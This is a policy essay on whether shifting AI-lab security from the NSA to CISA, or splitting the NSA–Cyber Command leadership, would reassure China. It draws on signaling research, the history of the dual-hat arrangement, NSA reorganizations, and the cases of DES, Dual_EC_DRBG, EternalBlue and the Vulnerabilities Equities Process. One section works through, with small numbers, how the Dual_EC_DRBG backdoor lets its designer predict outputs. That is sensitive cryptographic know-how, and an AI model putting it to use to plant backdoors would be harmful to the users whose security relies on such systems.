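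Debt relief, the costly signal, lowered the average rating among think tank researchers by half a point. No message reassured the policymakers, who had started out as the most worried group by about a point. The complaint about hypocrisy made policymakers and the public slightly more worried. The appeal to mutual gains was only talk, but it lowered the average rating among security specialists by half a point.

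The policymakers' result is the most worrying for the proposal, since people like them would interpret the signal. But it is fairly weak evidence, because four versions of the survey would leave only about 64 policymakers in each group, few enough to miss a modest effect. The contrast between the two studies may matter more, since an unnamed country could shift expert opinion a great deal by behaving well, while China's debt relief shifted one group's opinion slightly. The studies differ in other ways, but a named rival has a reputation that a survey can't remove. The NSA would have the same problem in Beijing, and CISA might share it by association.

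Officials also tend to be too sure of their judgments. Lin and Ralston cite research by Jeffrey Friedman, who found that when national security officials rated a statement 90% likely to be true, it was true only 58% of the time. A Chinese official who is 90% certain that lab protection is a cover for hacking might be just as overconfident, and would need unusually strong evidence to reconsider.

### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

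Survey researchers show the signal to every participant, but in a government somebody has to notice it and decide that it is worth a leader's time. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) used archives to study this process in three cases: British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and US judgments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied heavily on what they already believed and on personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Neither group followed costly signals as consistently as signaling theory suggests. Lin and Ralston cite the book for the point that leaders and intelligence services read adversaries differently because they have different training.

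A reorganization is a weak signal to both intelligence analysts and leaders. If the United States moved lab protection from the NSA to CISA, Chinese analysts would probably notice, because the move would show up in laws, budgets and job advertisements. But analysts who judge a rival by its capabilities would find that the NSA had as many hackers as before. They might mention the change briefly and conclude that the threat was the same. A Chinese leader might never read about the change, or might see it as little more than a quarrel between American departments.

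An American president could get around this by explaining the arrangement to China's leader in person, but the leader would judge the president's sincerity at least as much as the arrangement, and might reassess both under the next president. Vivid evidence can also do damage. A defector's account of a guard handing a lab's software flaws to the NSA would quickly reach China's top leaders. A barrier may therefore be worth more for preventing such a story than for any good impression it makes on its own.

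Yarhi-Milo used the archives of two democracies that were assessing dictatorships before the age of cyber operations. Chinese leaders may use their intelligence services differently, but the records that would show whether they do are mostly closed.

Other work on American archives suggests that advisers influence presidents' decisions. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two coauthors (2024) studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. *The Damocles Delusion*, which analyzed the text of published American documents from the Cold War, found that officials saw more threat from the Soviet Union and China when they felt America was more powerful. If the same is true of China's leaders, they could become harder to reassure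 as they grow more confident in China's power.

Groups do not reliably correct these tendencies. In a large experiment that Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two coauthors published in 2025, groups initially gave higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. In three earlier experiments by a team that also included Wayne and Kertzer, groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favor conflict, including devaluing an offer because a rival made it. If a committee in Beijing has already decided what the NSA is doing at American labs, it may pay little attention to who replaces the NSA there.

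### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested the separation of agencies or the protection of AI labs, and no published study appears to have. Research on cyber conflict has mostly asked how people respond to an attack, rather than which agency defends a network. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), for instance, found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) examined how an attack's secrecy affects support for retaliation.

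A direct test would be fairly simple. Chinese respondents would read that 20 American officials had begun working at an AI lab to protect its newest model from theft. Each person would get one of seven versions, chosen at random:

1. The officials come from the NSA.
2. They come from the NSA, and its director no longer leads Cyber Command.
3. They come from a new agency in the Department of War that neither spies nor attacks.
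4. They come from CISA.
5. They come from CISA, and the American government promises that nothing they learn will reach the NSA's hackers or Cyber Command.
6. They come from CISA, under the same promise, and they report software flaws to the makers. Chinese engineers have compared the resulting repairs with flaws they had found themselves, and the two match well.
7. They come from the NSA, but under the same promise and with the same evidence as in version 6.

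The main outcome would be each respondent's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that what the officials learn will help the United States hack Chinese networks. If the estimate were no lower for version 4 than for version 1, moving the work to CISA would not have reassured that audience. Comparing versions 6 and 7 would show whether a defense-only body adds any reassurance once there is a barrier that China can partly check.

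Respondents should also choose a response, such as doing nothing, speeding up military AI or preparing to sabotage the lab. They should separately estimate how likely the United States is to use the model itself against China, since people who trust the guards may still fear the model. The researchers should measure trust in the United States before anyone reads the story, because suspicious people may discount the evidence.

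Sample size is the main practical difficulty. If half the respondents to one version think the officials' work will probably help American hackers, reliably detecting a drop to 40% in another version would take about 390 people per group, or roughly 2,700 in all. That is feasible with the Chinese public but not with specialists. Serving officials would be unlikely to take part, so researchers might recruit scholars from Chinese foreign policy institutes and use only versions 1, 4 and 7. With 100 scholars in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. American experts are easier to reach, and could answer a mirror version about a Chinese lab guarded either by China's Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad, or by a purely defensive Chinese agency.

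A wargame could then test whether anyone notices the separation without a researcher pointing it out. One team, playing intelligence analysts, would receive 40 reports about American AI, only one of which described the new arrangement, and write a one-page brief. A second team, playing the leaders, would see only the brief and decide how to respond. If few briefs mentioned the separation, a good survey result would overstate its potential effect in practice.

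## The debate over one leader for the NSA and Cyber Command

One officer still heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, though American officials have argued since 2010 about splitting the jobs. President Obama came to favor a split, appointees of President Trump tried to force it through, and Congress passed laws to slow it down. Nobody has tested how Chinese officials would react to separate heads. The debate matters for AI labs because many people in Washington mean this split when they talk about separating cyber missions.

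### How one officer came to hold both jobs

The Pentagon once had one task force for defending military networks and another for offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which absorbed both task forces and began operating in 2010. His order combined defense and offense, which the proposal for AI labs would keep separate.

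The new command relied on the NSA for staff, equipment, networks and intelligence. The fullest public account of the relationship is Di Pane's (2019) report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* Many employees did intelligence work for the NSA and switched to military operations when Cyber Command needed them. Only the law separated the two kinds of work. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the NSA may spy on foreign powers but may not destroy their data or damage their machines. Title 10 gives the armed forces that power. But the NSA may lend intelligence, technology and people to a Title 10 operation, and no law stops Cyber Command from spying.

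Having one officer in charge also gave the two organizations someone to settle their disputes. Suppose the NSA has been reading a foreign army's email through a hidden way into its network, and Cyber Command wants to use the same way in to shut the network down. The attack would expose the intrusion, and the NSA would lose its source. An officer who leads both can weigh the lost intelligence against the value of the attack and decide that day. Two officers who disagreed might have to take the dispute to the defense secretary or the National Security Council.

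### Snowden and the certification law

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, and Obama appointed five outside experts to review its work. That December the group advised that different people should lead the NSA and Cyber Command, noting that military doctrine does not normally put intelligence officers in control of combat. The group also wanted the next NSA director to be a civilian and advised moving network protection out of the agency. The White House rejected separate heads a few days before it published the group's report. It said a split would require elaborate coordination procedures and could lead the two organizations to duplicate each other's capabilities.

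Obama had changed his position by 2016. His defense secretary, Ash Carter, and his director of national intelligence, James Clapper, both wanted a split. Clapper, who had helped design the dual-hat arrangement, told senators shortly before leaving office that it no longer served the NSA or the other spy agencies, according to testimony quoted on the legal database vLex. Defense and intelligence officials had said the two organizations were too much for one person to manage, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016). Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, thought a split would be premature and vowed to block it.

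McCain's side largely won. The annual defense law passed in late 2016 bars the defense secretary from ending the dual-hat arrangement unless the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, both certify that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. According to Di Pane, Congress also required that, before a split, the two organizations have the infrastructure they need and systems for planning operations without interfering with each other, and that Cyber Command's teams be trained, equipped and fully operational.

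In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, Obama (2016) accepted the law but objected to these conditions. He argued that the dual-hat arrangement had made sense while Cyber Command was young and needed the NSA's skills, but that the command had since matured and each organization should have a leader who could concentrate on it. He still wanted the two to keep using their shared capabilities, and he planned to separate them in phases so that the NSA could keep supporting Cyber Command's operations during the transition.

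Trump inherited the question, and in an August 2017 memorandum reprinted by CustomsMobile, he ordered that Cyber Command become a full combatant command, equal in rank to the commands that fight America's wars. He also asked for a recommendation on its future relationship with the NSA. Cyber Command gained its new rank in May 2018 and filled all 133 of its planned teams the same month. That removed one of the practical objections to a split, but Congress then added others. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants more answers on cyber operations and tools* (2019) described a bill that would require both organizations to have robust systems for coordinating national intelligence operations, as well as military ones, before they could separate.

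### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

A few political appointees at the Pentagon tried to end the dual-hat in December 2020, weeks before Trump left office, and military leaders rebuffed them. The certification law strengthened those leaders' position because the appointees needed the chairman's signature as well as the secretary's.

The Biden administration took a slower approach. In 2022 Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led a small group that reviewed the arrangement. The group's report is not public, but General Paul Nakasone, who then held both jobs, said it had found "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". In December 2022 Congress also ordered a Pentagon study of Cyber Command's forces. The study's many questions, which appear in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command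 for cyber operations*, included whether or how having one person in both posts helps each organization.

The idea returned with Trump. In April 2025 he had Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fire General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, and Wendy Noble, Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA. The administration gave no reason, and Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit. Officials then planned to choose a new deputy and decide the future of the dual-hat, according to The Record's *New leadership picks for Cyber Command, NSA coming soon*. If they split the jobs, the NSA might get its first civilian director, and Cyber Command might be led by a three-star officer instead of a four-star one. Lowering the rank would have required Congress to act, since the law that established Cyber Command requires its commander to be a full general or admiral.

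By about September 2025 the administration had given up on splitting the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*, based on unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth and other senior officials expected a split to take up to three years, and fully putting the organizations back together to take another three. It also reported that they were pleased with Lieutenant General William Hartman, who had been running both as acting chief. There seems to have been no formal order, and Hegseth had told senators in June that the administration reserved the right to review the question.

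Congress made it harder to give the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders. The defense law that Trump signed in December 2025 bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander. According to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, this effectively preserves the dual-hat. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes the ban as applying unless specific conditions are met.

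The same law directs the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The director also commands the military's offensive cyber forces, and the law makes it harder to give the two jobs to different people.

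The White House passed over Hartman and nominated Joshua Rudd, an Army general from the special forces with little experience in cyber operations. Rudd told senators in January 2026 that he would be "objective" about the dual-hat arrangement but that the unity of effort it provides was important for supporting troops quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*. The Senate confirmed him in March, and by April he firmly supported the arrangement. In his written testimony, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he credits it with letting him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war".

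The Congressional Research Service still called the dual-hat a "perennial question" in August 2026. It linked this to the newer question of whether the United States should have a separate military service for cyberspace, alongside the Army and Navy. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that in September Rudd was still leading both organizations and had begun reorganizing the NSA, with unclear effects on its ties to Cyber Command. No public move to split the two jobs has followed.

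### Speed and shared intelligence

Nearly everyone who has recently held both jobs has said that having one leader speeds up decisions, and the claim is plausible. They know the work better than outsiders do, though they also have an interest in keeping their powers. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doesn't have that interest, and he also wrote that the arrangement helps each organization do more than it could alone. However, Clapper, who knew the arrangement equally well, wanted to end it.

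Public evidence can't settle the debate, because the NSA and Cyber Command have never had separate heads and so there is no period of split leadership to compare with. Even after Haugh's dismissal, a single acting chief ran both. Nobody has published figures on how often the two organizations want to use the same foreign network for different purposes, or on how long it takes to resolve such a dispute.

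In 2018 the NSA and Cyber Command formed the Russia Small Group to protect the midterm elections from Russian interference. Di Pane counts it as a success for Cyber Command. But the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI also took part, and neither answered to the general who led the NSA and Cyber Command. The operation is good evidence that these agencies can work closely together, but weaker evidence that they need a shared leader to do so.

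The argument about shared staff is somewhat stronger. Di Pane cites testimony that an average Army cyber operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training. If a split forced people who work for both organizations to choose one, the other could take years to replace them. But this loss of staff would depend on how the government carried out the split, since two leaders could still agree to lend each other staff, as Obama's plan assumed they would.

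A separate cyber service might eventually reduce the shortage. In June 2026 an expert commission proposed one with about 20,000 active-duty members, at an initial cost of $10 billion to $11 billion. The service would recruit and train people for Cyber Command, which might then borrow fewer from the NSA. Creating the service would not require changing who commands either organization.

The estimate that separation would take three years and recovery three more is probably the strongest evidence for keeping the dual-hat, although it comes from unnamed officials. It suggests that after 15 years the organizations share so much that splitting them would be slow and risky. A Chinese analyst could conclude from the same estimate that what NSA staff learn at an AI lab can easily reach the people who attack networks. American commanders have also said for years, in testimony that rivals can read,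 that intelligence moves quickly between the NSA and Cyber Command.

### Overload, rivalry and concentrated power

The simplest argument for a split is that the two jobs are too big for one person. Together, the organizations have tens of thousands of staff and budgets in the billions. But a civilian deputy oversees most of the NSA's daily work and passes only the most important matters to the director, which makes the load more manageable than it sounds. Because much of the NSA already works without the director's close attention, a shared leader may also do less to unite the two organizations than supporters suggest.

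The NSA had lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump returned to office, and Rudd concentrated on managing the agency in his first months after taking over on March 20, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). Critics of the shared post would expect this when one of the two organizations is in trouble, but there is no public evidence that Cyber Command suffered as a result.

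The events of 2025 are clearer evidence of a different drawback to having one leader. Because Haugh held both posts, his dismissal left the NSA and Cyber Command without a permanent leader for more than eleven months. If the posts had been separate, the president would have had to fire two people to have the same effect.

Critics also say that whichever organization the leader favors will get more than its share, but they disagree about which one that is. Some intelligence officials think Cyber Command takes resources from the NSA. Others think the NSA's caution holds Cyber Command back, because spies want to stay hidden in foreign networks and an attack can give them away. Both complaints may be justified, since a commander could borrow the NSA's staff freely and still refuse to risk its sources. Competition over money has probably eased because Cyber Command now controls a budget of nearly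 $4 billion, but access to foreign networks is harder to divide.

Another worry is that Cyber Command will expose the NSA's hacking tools by using them too often. Di Pane agrees that this is a danger but attributes it to Cyber Command's dependence on the NSA rather than to the shared leader. The problem would remain under two leaders if the organizations kept sharing tools, so a split would help only if Cyber Command also built its own tools.

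After Snowden's leaks, critics who feared concentrated power asked whether one military officer should control both mass surveillance and cyberwarfare. Some people in the intelligence agencies still dislike having a general in charge of the NSA. Appointing a civilian director would address that complaint, and a civilian might be more willing to refuse a request from the military. But Snowden's main disclosures concerned what the NSA collected and how, and its surveillance programs would have been just as large if someone else had led Cyber Command.

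The public evidence doesn't settle the debate. Splitting the two jobs would probably slow some decisions and make the leadership less fragile, but nobody outside the government can say how large either effect would be.

### The missing foreign audience

The argument that separate heads would reassure foreign governments does not appear in the main public documents: Obama's signing statement, Di Pane's report and the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 paper. It is also missing from The Record's accounts of the 2025 decisions, which give the views of supporters and opponents at some length. Obama's statement mentions reassuring only European allies, which the defense law was meant to do through military funding. Officials may have discussed the effect on rivals in secret, perhaps in Dunford's review, but they have not made it part of the public case.

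Participants in the debate often describe foreign governments as opponents. In 2025, Senate Democrats cited growing threats from China and Russia when they warned Trump not to end the dual-hat. The organizers of the commission on a cyber service asked it how to secure America's "strategic superiority" in cyberspace. The defensive intentions Rudd mentioned in his April testimony were China's, and he didn't believe in them. He told senators that China was gaining influence across the Pacific while claiming that everything it did was self-defense. A Chinese general could be just as skeptical that the NSA's work at American AI labs is defensive.

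Some Americans wanted a split so that Cyber Command could launch more attacks, a prospect that would alarm a rival. Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* reported in April 2025 that separation could allow this because Cyber Command's leader would no longer have to protect the NSA's hidden access to foreign networks. Mike Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, wanted the country to "start going on offense" in cyberspace.

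Splitting the two jobs to give American attackers a free hand could make China more suspicious of American help to AI labs. Suppose a Chinese official is 50% confident that the help is protective. The official thinks a government that exploits its protection of labs would split the jobs 60% of the time, to give its attackers more freedom, and a protective government only 30% of the time. Seeing a split would then lower the official's confidence to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the arguments of 2025 better than the assumption that a split would appeal mainly to peaceful governments. A president who wanted a split to reassure anyone would have to explain it very differently, and might still not be believed.

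### What a split would leave in place

Ending the dual-hat, even for the best of reasons, would not give AI labs the separation they need. In his April testimony, Rudd described the NSA as an agency that supports combat, a member of the intelligence community, and the security overseer for vital national security systems. The NSA would keep all three roles after a split. Spying and military attack would have separate leaders, but the protection of networks would remain inside a spy agency.

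| Work | Who does it now | Who would do it after a split |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on foreign networks | NSA, under Rudd | NSA, under its own director |
| Military cyberattack | Cyber Command, under Rudd | Cyber Command, under its own commander |
| NSA help to AI labs | NSA, under Rudd | NSA, under its own director |

If one of the 20 NSA employees in the earlier example found a software flaw at the lab, having separate leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command would not keep the flaw from the NSA's own hackers, because the hackers and the employees defending the lab would still work for the same director. The NSA could then pass what it learned to Cyber Command, as it does now.

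Supporters of a split have generally wanted that cooperation to continue, and the law also encourages it. Before the two organizations can separate, the secretary and the chairman must certify that Cyber Command will not become unacceptably less effective. A split that cut Cyber Command off from the NSA's knowledge would probably fail that test. A split would be most likely to pass if information still flowed as freely as before, and an exploitative government would have little reason to avoid such a split.

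Cyber Command can also learn from companies without going through the NSA. Rudd described a voluntary program called UNDERADVISEMENT, through which more than a hundred companies exchange information with the command. He told senators that such sharing helps companies defend themselves and improves Cyber Command's ability to act against the hackers who threaten them. If an AI lab reported a Chinese intrusion through a program like this, the report could help the command plan an operation in response, even if the NSA had a separate leader.

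A split might still reassure a rival a little. Cyber Command's leader would have to ask the NSA's director to use a lab's secrets in an attack, and a civilian director who valued the trust of AI companies could refuse. The request might also leave records that Congress could inspect. These checks would matter most to a government that feared destructive attacks more than spying. But the director would have much less reason to refuse the NSA's own spies, who can use the same secrets to help prepare an attack.

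Moving the job of defending AI labs out of the NSA would be a separate reform from ending the dual-hat, and the laws that protect the dual-hat would do little to prevent it. The certification test applies to ending the dual-hat, and the 2025 spending ban covers the powers of Cyber Command's commander, which are legally distinct from those of the NSA's director even while Rudd holds both posts. A president could therefore leave Rudd in both jobs and still assign CISA to defend the labs, though Congress would have to reassign the AI security guidance it gave the director if it wanted that work to move too.

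## Protection and espionage inside the NSA

Splitting the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command would leave the people who protect AI labs in the same agency as the people who break into foreign networks. The NSA has done both kinds of work since the 1950s, and the two sometimes conflict. The agency usually keeps secret how it resolves these conflicts, but leaks, lawsuits and outside cryptographers have exposed a few cases in detail.

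### The Information Assurance Directorate

For years the Information Assurance Directorate did the NSA's protective work. It made codes and keys for the military, approved encryption equipment, wrote security advice and tested government networks by attacking them. In early 2016 it had about 3,000 people. The Signals Intelligence Directorate, which did the spying, had about eight times as many, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), a national security blog post.

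The two directorates could easily disagree over an equities decision, because the defenders would want a flaw fixed and the spies would want to use it. Curtis Dukes, who led the defenders, told FCW (2016), a trade magazine, that the two sides tried to agree on which flaws to disclose. If they couldn't, the NSA's director decided. The director, Admiral Michael Rogers, also led Cyber Command, so the person settling these disputes was in charge of the defenders, the spies and the military's attackers.

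### The 2013 advice and the 2016 merger

The experts whom Obama appointed after Snowden's leaks proposed making the NSA's defensive directorate a separate agency within the Department of Defense, according to a White House summary (2013). The full recommendation, which emptywheel reprints, gives three main reasons. NSA hackers who have found a way into a device may resist a patch that would shut them out. Senior managers notice successful spying operations more than steady defensive work, which rarely produces a dramatic success. And many experts outside the government no longer trusted the NSA's commitment to defense.

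The group would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist taking them out of the defense budget. Its fallback was a Defense Information Assurance Agency that would answer to the Pentagon's cyber policy officials rather than intelligence chiefs.

The group did not want an information barrier. It thought people learn from both breaking into systems and defending them, and wrote that collaboration between the two sides "could and must occur" after a split. Its plan might have helped defenders win more arguments in Washington, since their chief could have taken a dispute to the defense secretary instead of losing it inside the NSA. But a rival would have had little reason to think that the new agency kept its discoveries from American hackers.

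Obama did not adopt the plan, and in 2016 the NSA did roughly the opposite. A reorganization called NSA21 merged the operational parts of the two directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Adam Schiff, then the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended the idea on the grounds that a flaw that needs patching at home can often be used to collect intelligence abroad. This overlap is also why the review group saw a conflict of interest. Some of the NSA's defensive staff worried that companies would be less willing to work with them if they looked like part of the spying side.

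Matishak reports that current and former NSA officials consider the merger a failure that left the agency more confused. In October 2019 the NSA again created a separate defensive arm, the Cybersecurity Directorate, headed by Anne Neuberger. The new directorate published more warnings than the old one had and later opened a center for working with companies. It also relied on the spies' knowledge of foreign hackers and answered to the same director as they did.

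### The five mission centers

The NSA is reorganizing again. In September 2026, Rudd told the staff that the agency would replace its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the work would probably begin in October, and Matishak's sources expected all five centers to be fully running by January.

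According to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026), each center will have its own mission director. Matishak's sources expected the NSA's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, to go into the global intelligence center. If it does, the agency's best-known hackers and its network defenders will report to different directors under Rudd, which is more separation than NSA21 allowed. But Rudd aims to get intelligence to battlefields faster, and nobody has described a barrier between the centers.

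It is not clear where the staff who protect AI will end up. The NSA founded its AI Security Center in 2023 inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the defenders' office for working with companies. That office's future was undecided in September, and public reporting on the reorganization has not placed the AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, in any of the five centers. The two obvious candidates are the cybersecurity center and the AI center. In the cybersecurity center, the staff would report to a chief whose main job is protection. The AI center will presumably also help the agency's spies use AI, so putting the staff there would make one person responsible for both protecting the labs and using their models.

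### Unexplained numbers in two encryption standards

An organization chart cannot show which mission takes priority when protection and espionage conflict. One of the oldest publicly documented cases is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 for its unclassified data, and banks and other companies then used it widely.

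DES scrambles data using eight fixed tables of numbers. While working on the cipher, IBM's designers found that an attacker could encrypt many pairs of slightly different messages, compare the results and sometimes work back to the key. The NSA already knew about this attack and asked IBM to keep it secret. The designers chose tables that resisted it, but the secrecy kept them from explaining their choice, and some outside cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and found that DES withstood it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that this was deliberate. In a history that the NSA later declassified, an agency historian also wrote that the NSA had worked with IBM to strengthen the tables.

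The same historian recorded that the NSA asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Few organizations other than large governments would have paid for one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

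The NSA put protection first when it helped close a hole in the tables that any talented foreign mathematician might have found. But it also pushed for a short key, a weakness that at first only a rich government could exploit. American officials call this kind of weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had written one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. Someone who knows a hidden relation between them can predict the generator's output.

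The trick also works with ordinary arithmetic, if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23:

1. The designer chooses Q = 5 and a secret number, 3. Then 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, so P = 10. The designer publishes P and Q and keeps the 3 secret.
2. A user's computer starts from a hidden internal number, say 7. It raises Q to that power and outputs the remainder. Since 5⁷ leaves 17, the output is 17.
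3. The computer then raises P to the same power to get its next internal number. Since 10⁷ leaves 14, the new internal number is 14.
4. The designer sees only the output, 17, and raises it to the secret power. Since 17³ leaves 14, the designer now has the computer's new internal number.
5. The next output will be the remainder of 5¹⁴, which is 13. The designer can calculate this, and every output after it, before the computer produces it.

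Step 4 works because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Raising Q to the 7th power and then cubing the result gives the same answer as cubing Q to get P and then raising P to the 7th power. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret 3 by trial and error. The real constants were so large that outsiders had no practical way to find the relation between them. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so the holder of the secret has to test about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

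Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that someone could hold such a secret, though they could not tell whether anyone did. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Nobody has published the secret number, so the proof is incomplete, but most cryptographers find the evidence strong enough to treat the generator as an NSA back door.

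The back door did not remain exclusive to the NSA. Juniper Networks, an American company, built Dual_EC_DRBG into its firewalls with a different value for Q. In 2012 intruders changed that value in Juniper's code, presumably to one whose secret they knew. This would have let them decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls, whose buyers included American government agencies. Juniper did not announce the problem until December 2015.

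DES and Dual_EC_DRBG both contained numbers that nobody would explain. The DES tables looked suspicious for more than a decade although they protected users, while the Dual_EC_DRBG constants exposed users despite approval from a civilian standards agency. An outsider who saw only the published standards could not have told which numbers were meant to protect users and which were meant to expose them.

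### One Windows flaw kept and another reported

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An attacker could use it to take over a computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. In May 2017 The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the tool brought in a great deal of intelligence and the agency kept it.

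In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Once the NSA understood that EternalBlue was probably among them, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May hackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware. WannaCry hit more than 150 countries and briefly disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

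The NSA can fairly reply that the patch was available two months before WannaCry and that the victims had not installed it. But a warning in 2012 would have allowed five years to fix the flaw instead of two months, and Microsoft had no public patch for some older versions of Windows until the attack was under way. The intelligence from those five years may have been very valuable, but nobody outside the government can weigh it against the damage.

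There were other cases besides EternalBlue. The first tools the Shadow Brokers released exploited flaws in network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey concludes from interviews and the government's stated policy that the NSA almost certainly should have told the three companies. China may know this history firsthand. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group often linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have copied them from an NSA attack.

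The NSA made the opposite choice about another Windows flaw, which Microsoft patched in January 2020. Windows 10 uses digital certificates to check who made a program or runs a website. Windows compared the public key on a certificate with one it trusted, but did not check a constant used to calculate that key. A forger could copy the trusted key, substitute a constant that made the key match a secret the forger had chosen, and sign a malicious program that Windows would accept as genuine.

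The NSA's hackers could have used such a flaw in many ways, but the agency reported it to Microsoft and, for the first time, agreed to take public credit. Neuberger presented this as part of an effort to build trust. In April 2021 Microsoft also credited the NSA with reporting critical flaws in Exchange, its email server software.

These disclosures made the flaws less useful for the NSA's own spying, so they are better evidence than a speech. But the American military also used Windows 10 on a huge scale, and a foreign service that found the flaw could have used it against the networks the NSA has to protect. The agency also chooses which disclosures to announce and has no reason to reveal the flaws it keeps.

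### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The NSA is not supposed to make these choices alone. Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for equities decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies take part. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in a cybersecurity newsletter, sets out how the procedure works under its original charter:

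1. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five days to reply if either choice would affect their own offensive or defensive work.
3. If the agencies disagree, a review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to report the flaw. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders each year, or within a business day of learning that criminals or foreign hackers are using the flaw.

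The board includes the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command, and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Homeland Security can speak for civilian defenders, but other members can outvote it. Software companies have no seat. The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, such as warning only selected organizations or restricting how the government uses the flaw.

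Agencies can withhold from the board any flaws they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms, though they must tell the board how many they withhold. Under the earlier policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released in redacted form, agencies must also give special handling to flaws disclosed to them by private companies before those flaws enter the process. An AI lab that told an agency about a weakness in its software therefore could not assume that only defenders would hear of it.

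For several years the process barely worked. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that the NSA reviewed its own discoveries between 2010 and 2013 but did not bring them to the National Security Council as intended under the charter. The NSA was probably using EternalBlue during part of that time. In January 2014 Obama made disclosure the default, but the NSA did not report the EternalBlue flaw to Microsoft until after the theft. A revised charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry, put the National Security Council in charge and gave more weight to the public's interest.

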